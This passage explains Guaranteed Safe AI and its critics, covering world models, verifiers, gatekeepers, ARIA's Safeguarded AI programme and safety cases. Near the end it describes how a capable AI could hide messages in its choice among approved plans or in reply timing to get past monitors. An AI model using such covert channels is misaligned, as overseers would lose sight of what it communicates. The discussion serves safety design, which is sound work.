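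Their example of a simple statistical guarantee is a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a failure, from which they conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This is only probable because a car with exactly that failure rate would pass the test 37% of the time. Even this conclusion assumes that conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them.

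Proponents of Guaranteed Safe AI also cite bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence for having a theory but weaker evidence for proofs, because bridge engineers achieved the lower rate with measured material strengths and generous safety margins.

A world model doesn't remove the need for evidence about the real world either. Suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and that somebody has proved a policy safe for n steps within the model. Then

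```
chance that the policy is safe in reality ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ
```

As with the missed hazards, small errors add up, so an ε of 0.1% guarantees only 90% over 100 steps. ε must come from data or a well-tested theory, since the proof can't supply it.

### Grades of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked as intended:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
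|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | trained black-box simulator | intuitions of human judges | ad hoc tests |
| 2 | learned causal models, tested against models that people have made | natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | standard set of tests |
| 3 | causal models that experts have fully audited | handwritten, for limited properties | randomised tests built from templates |
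| 4 | models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | logic, with neural networks for some concepts | automated search for failures |
| 5 | none, because the specification covers all possible worlds | parts written by AI and all audited by people | the same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | handwritten, for comprehensive properties | search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
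| 7 | | everything that humans might want, in all contexts | the same, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | the same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | proved upper limit on the chance of failure |
| 10 | | | the same, with a proof that people can read |

The numbers are not comparable across columns. Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees. They consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, because people need to understand only the small program that checks the proof. They allow different levels within one system, such as a rigorous model of the machinery and a looser one of the people around it.

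A high level in one column can't make up for a low level in another. The car that swapped the concepts of pedestrian and red light had a level 4 specification, because its rules were logical and a neural network decided what "pedestrian" meant. A level 10 proof about those rules would not have revealed the swap.

### Starting from the hardware

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also worked on the 2024 proposal, made a more sweeping one in their 2023 paper, *Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI* (artificial general intelligence). Dalrymple and colleagues are more cautious and say that the 2024 proposal may not be the only route to quantitative guarantees.

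Tegmark and Omohundro begin with physical devices because attackers have broken into formally verified systems through weaknesses in the hardware, for instance by accessing one row of a memory chip so often that bits flip in the next. They want sensors, memory and processors with proofs based on physics, and a protocol that reveals any failure or tampering. Larger systems would be built from these parts, and their proofs would use the proofs for the parts. Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest replacing neural networks, where possible, with ordinary programs that people can verify, whereas the 2024 proposal keeps the network and checks what it does.

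Several of the near-term examples need only modest specifications. One is a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and another is AI hardware that stops working outside a permitted area or after a set time. "Within this area" and "before this date" are much easier to define than "safe", although the proof still depends on a clock and a position sensor.

Engineers would derive the most ambitious version of the world model from the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues consider current theories reliable enough for everything that today's AI systems can affect, but they expect the computation to be immense. Physics alone also can't determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on how human cells happen to be built.

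### Who supplies the variables

Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and for parts of self-driving cars. They choose the variables, as Evans and Grefenstette chose "zero" and "successor" for ∂ILP, and they usually know what they have left out. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that this can work for systems that deal with the economy, ecosystems or large numbers of people. For those systems, language models could write the world model as a program, which experts could then audit.

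The formal definition also covers how real states relate to the model's variables. The policy receives observations, while safety usually depends on the true state, so the world model has to describe how observations arise, including every kind of perception error. This correctly makes the runway camera problem part of the world model, but doesn't solve it. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that specifying safety for the whole system can make the problem easier, since "the car touches nobody" is reasonably clear, while nobody can define a correct pedestrian detector.

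People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that an accurate model of human behaviour would amount to an AGI. They suggest listing everything a person might do, without probabilities, and proving the system safe for all of it. An invented example shows how restrictive this can be. Suppose a pedestrian stands one metre from a car's lane and can move at 3 metres per second in any direction. She could be in the lane in a third of a second. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared, with no reaction time, can be sure of stopping by then only if it is travelling at about 8 kilometres per hour or less. The proof would be valid, but the car would have to slow to that speed whenever it passed someone standing that close to its lane, such as at a bus stop. To let it drive faster, its engineers would have to assume something about what pedestrians usually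 do, and the guarantee would then depend on that assumption.

### World models learned from data

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, another of the 2024 co-authors, wants to learn the world model and keep track of how uncertain it is. Nora Ammann, also a co-author, refers to his plan as "Cautious Scientist AI" in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ordinary neural networks are often confidently wrong in new situations. Bengio's system would instead consider many theories and give each a probability based on the data:

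```
P(theory | data) is proportional to P(data | theory) × P(theory)
```

Suppose three theories about a new drug fit the evidence, with probabilities of 90%, 9.9% and 0.1%, and only the least likely one predicts deaths. A system that used only the most likely theory would call the drug safe, while one that kept all three would report a 0.1% chance that the drug kills. People could then decide whether to accept that risk.

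Nobody can do this calculation exactly for realistic theories, because there are far too many of them. Bengio's approach trains a neural network to sample theories roughly in proportion to their probabilities. More training and more samples bring the result closer to the exact answer, but at any point the system may have missed something. Even a perfect sampler that drew 1,000 theories about the drug would miss the dangerous one 37% of the time. An imperfect network might hardly ever produce it, and then the samples would look reassuring for much longer.

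Dalrymple and colleagues place this approach at level 2, or at level 4 if the model passes further checks. People could test whether the system gives enough weight to theories that scientists already hold. They could also favour theories that keep their meaning when translated into ordinary language and back, although this would not reveal an omission in the first version, as with the Texas traffic rules. A learned variable called "toxic" can have the wrong meaning for the same reason that a learned "pedestrian" can.

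### Writing "harm" as a formula

An appendix to the 2024 paper sketches a definition of harm. It uses a causal model, a set of equations that also give the outcome if somebody had acted differently. Each outcome has a value between 0 and 1, and the model includes a default value for what one would normally expect. An action x causes harm if there is an alternative x′ for which all of this holds:

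```
value of the actual outcome < default value
doing x rather than x′ caused the actual outcome rather than another one
value of the actual outcome < value of that other outcome
```

Suppose a medical chatbot recommends a cream that leaves a patient's skin health at 0.6, when another cream would have brought it to 0.9. If the default is 0.5, the advice did no harm, because the patient is better off than expected. If the default is 0.7, the same advice was harmful. Someone has to set the default, and reasonable people will disagree about it. Dalrymple and colleagues say society should ideally decide its risk criteria through collective deliberation.

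Causation is also hard to define. If two doctors each prescribe a fatal dose, the patient would still have died if only one had done so. By a simple "what if" test, then, neither doctor caused the death. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that the full definition of causation is more complicated than their summary. They present the full definition as a starting point and call using it in a complex world model "to put it mildly, a challenge".

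Engineers could replace harm with something measurable, such as whether patients report pain. This works until a capable system optimizes the measure itself, for example by recommending strong painkillers to everybody. More capable systems therefore need more accurate specifications.

### Proofs without a list of states

Verification can cover infinitely many states without checking each one. Suppose a heating controller halves the difference e between the actual and the desired temperature every minute. The value of the function V(e) = e² is then divided by four every minute, which proves that the temperature approaches its target from any starting point.

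Engineers call V a Lyapunov function, and it serves as a certificate. For complicated systems, nobody can write one by hand. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, proposes training neural networks as certificates and checking them with a small trusted program. Grounding is therefore avoidable for physical systems too, at least in principle. But checking a neural certificate still requires proving that a property of the network holds over a whole region of states. In the 2025 verification competition, the tasks of this kind had states of only two to six numbers, far fewer than are needed to describe a power grid.

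### A translated program and a patient's question

The eight applications in the 2024 paper range from translating code to stabilising the climate. Code translation is the most tractable. An AI system translates a program from C into Rust, and a proof shows that the two versions do the same thing and that the new one has none of a list of security flaws. Take a C function that finds the midpoint of two whole numbers:

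```
int mid(int a, int b) { return (a + b) / 2; }
```

On most machines these numbers can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If a and b are both two billion, their sum is too large, and C doesn't define what happens next. The Rust version has to do something definite, so "both versions do the same thing" has no clear meaning for these inputs. Engineers must either exclude such inputs or decide what the new program should do with them. In the 2024 paper's terms, the world model includes limits on the inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. If that description omits the attacker's ability to measure how long the program takes, the proof doesn't cover secrets that leak through timing.

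Dalrymple and colleagues themselves raise the open-ended request that a chatbot never give harmful advice. For example, someone might ask it whether to stop taking blood-pressure tablets before an operation.

| | Translating `mid` | Advising the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the variables? | the definitions of the two languages | somebody who can model the patient's body, what the patient will understand, and what the patient will do |
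| How do real states map to them? | the inputs are already numbers | through the patient's own description, which may leave out another drug |
| Can people write the specification? | yes, once they have dealt with large inputs | only with an agreed default and a value for every outcome |
| Must the verifier list every state? | no, a solver can cover all 2⁶⁴ pairs of inputs at once | there is no formal statement to verify yet |

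One could instead ask that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this requires a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

Some of the other proposed applications are specified less formally. For a medical diagnosis agent, the specification is that it should diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment, and the world model is a model of the human body. These describe a goal, and nobody could give them to a verifier as they stand.

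### Objections from Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols and the world isn't made of symbols. In the passages Ammann quotes, he argues that any guarantee will concern a severely simplified picture of the world, and that a prover would need detailed data about the starting conditions. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified properties of its landing software, but they had no proof about the landing itself, and no proof that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the software from running.

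Dickson would accept rough estimates of failure rates, but he objects to promises of certainty about things like DNA synthesis machines, drones and chatbots. He also doubts that AI progress will make such guarantees feasible, because AI helps most with finding proofs, while the hardest work is modelling and specification. If writing the models required a superintelligent system, they would come too late to protect anyone from that system.

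Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests programs on randomly generated inputs. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says he likes formal verification but objects to exaggerated claims for it. Modern networks are far too large to verify directly. A proof about a world model avoids that difficulty, but he thinks it only replaces it with another, which is showing that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

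He makes two further points about using AI to write verified software instead of building general AI. He doubts that explicit programs will outperform machine learning at the tasks it does best. He also notes that a tool that only answers questions is easy to turn into an agent, because anyone can repeatedly ask it for the best next action and carry that action out.

Hatfield-Dodds is right that the difficulty moves into the model, but this can still help. Confirming how fast water can flow into a tank is far easier than predicting everything a black-box controller might do. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point with chess, whose rules are much simpler than a program that plays it well. For the patient's question, however, a model of the patient's body and mind would be harder to get right than the advice.

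### The replies

Ammann accepts that every guarantee is about a model. Her main answer is over-approximation. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true without being exact, and it may be enough to prove that nothing melts. It also needs much less starting data, because a limit can hold for a whole range of starting conditions. She adds that proofs needn't rule out all risk. They can show that a temperature has at most a 1% chance of exceeding a limit, or that an estimate will become correct with enough computing. The last kind is much weaker, as she acknowledges, because the estimate available today may still be wrong.

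One of her examples shows how much work remains. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and this approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. But nobody had proved a limit on how far the springs' behavior could differ from that of real rubber, which a safety proof would need.

Ammann also recommends monitors that compare the real world with the model and hand control to a simpler backup when the two diverge. In one such design, the verifier only has to show that the backup could still recover after the next two steps, which is much easier than proving the advanced controller safe forever. In a comment on her post, Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring an excellent idea that would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. This seems unfair, since the guarantee depends on the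 model being right and monitoring checks whether it still is. But a monitor can only detect differences that somebody has thought to measure, and the backup needs enough time to act.

A clever system might hide messages or dangerous side effects in an approved plan. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the plan is the only correct one, so that the system can choose only whether to answer. If 1,024 plans were acceptable, its choice among them could carry ten bits of hidden information. Another commenter pointed out that the system could also send signals by varying how long it takes to reply. Few practical tasks have exactly one right answer, so it is more realistic to limit the number of acceptable plans than to require a single one.

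The most specific disagreement is about DNA synthesis. Hatfield-Dodds said that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro commented that he and Tegmark had never proposed this. In their proposal, a biosafety board would approve a list of safe sequences, and a part of the synthesis machine that he calls a gatekeeper would provably refuse anything else. More generally, an untrusted AI would have to submit each solution with a proof that the solution meets the specification, and the gatekeeper would let it through only after verifying the proof.

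His answer works for the 2023 paper. Checking whether a sequence is on a list is as exact as checking the supplier on a payment, though the list would also have to allow for customers who order two approved pieces and join them. But the 2024 paper, which he co-wrote, includes an agent that verifies for any given sequence that the risk of harmful use stays below a limit. Ammann defends something close to this. To show that a virus can't infect people, she suggests checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and rejecting the sequence if any pair might let the virus in. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies. With 30 viral proteins and 5,000 human ones, there would be 150,000 pairs to check, which is manageable if each check is reliable. But the method may not catch everything. Influenza viruses attach to a sugar on the cell surface, so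 checking proteins alone isn't enough, and a sequence that codes for a poison can cause harm without entering cells as a virus does.

Omohundro argues more broadly that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, and that powerful AI will find every weakness in it. Engineers can design new systems to be verifiable instead of trying to verify existing ones, much as chip designers follow rules that make their circuits predictable. He expected AI to make this practical. The machine-written Lean proofs of 2026 support him on finding proofs, but there is much less evidence for models of the physical world. Ammann expects AI assistants to suggest parts of a model and to produce surprising consequences that expose mistakes, while experts make the final decisions.

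She also answers many of the objections by limiting Guaranteed Safe AI to subjects that science understands well, such as power grids and supply chains. She doesn't consider it promising for chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds replied that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they discuss whether it can work, but about the most powerful AI when they explain why it matters. He called the proposal "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this premature, since the paper was less than a year old and several funded projects would test the proposal.

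### ARIA's change of plan

Most of those tests were to come from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme that Dalrymple set up and Ammann now directs, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. The programme began in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027. The original plan had separate parts for mathematical tools, training AI to use them, and applications in business and industry. Success was supposed to build consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

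The Safeguarded AI programme first dropped the part for training AI. In an interview in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought AI would gain most of the skills the programme needed without its help, and said he would probably have selected none of the applicants. According to Ammann, the £18 million set aside for this work went to the tools.

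ARIA then changed the programme's applications, cancelling a planned second round of funding for systems that control physical processes and moving its main effort to cybersecurity. It had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to release powerful AI than a general chat service, assuming that companies might not make high-risk models openly available, but companies released them anyway. In her May 2026 plan, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

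By mid-2026, the most concrete result on ARIA's programme page came from a team working on medicine supply chains. The team had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, modelled their processes mathematically, and identified promising uses. It was still developing the product with industrial partners, so this wasn't yet the demonstration Hatfield-Dodds had asked for. A funding call that closed on 1 July offered money for building verified security software and, separately, for attacking it. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and air traffic control.

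A firewall is a sensible choice because its inputs are data packets, whose format engineers have already defined. An American programme also showed a decade ago that verified software could withstand determined attacks, even on a helicopter with people on board. But a firewall won't do much to test Dickson's objection, which concerns the physical world. The projects that might have tested it lost their second round, although the first-round projects continue and Ammann still hopes to return to power grids and medical devices as the tools improve.

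She acknowledges in her plan that some problems remain unsolved. As AI takes over the proofs, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, and the programme is funding ways for people to examine them. Dickson had asked how an outsider can know that a proof belongs to the machine in front of them, and the programme treats that question as open too. She also writes that how much AI can help people still depends on how reliable and well aligned it is, even though a proof can be checked without trusting the AI.

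### Proof within a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its premises may be theorems, test results, operating records or expert judgements. Dalrymple and colleagues ask developers for a safety case that may rest on experiments, theory or both, but they require it to include quantitative guarantees.

A laboratory that argues from evidence can address risks that nobody knows how to formalise. It can hire experts to try to get dangerous advice from a chatbot and report how often they succeeded, without formally defining "dangerous". The result is an estimate for those experts and methods, and a more skilled attacker might succeed more often. A proof covers every attack that the world model describes, however skilled the attacker, but it doesn't cover attacks that the model omits.

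The firewall would need both a proof and a safety case. The proof could show that the program never lets a forbidden packet through. The safety case would have to add evidence that the hardware runs the program correctly, that the list of forbidden packets is right, and that no engineer has connected the power station to the internet by another route.
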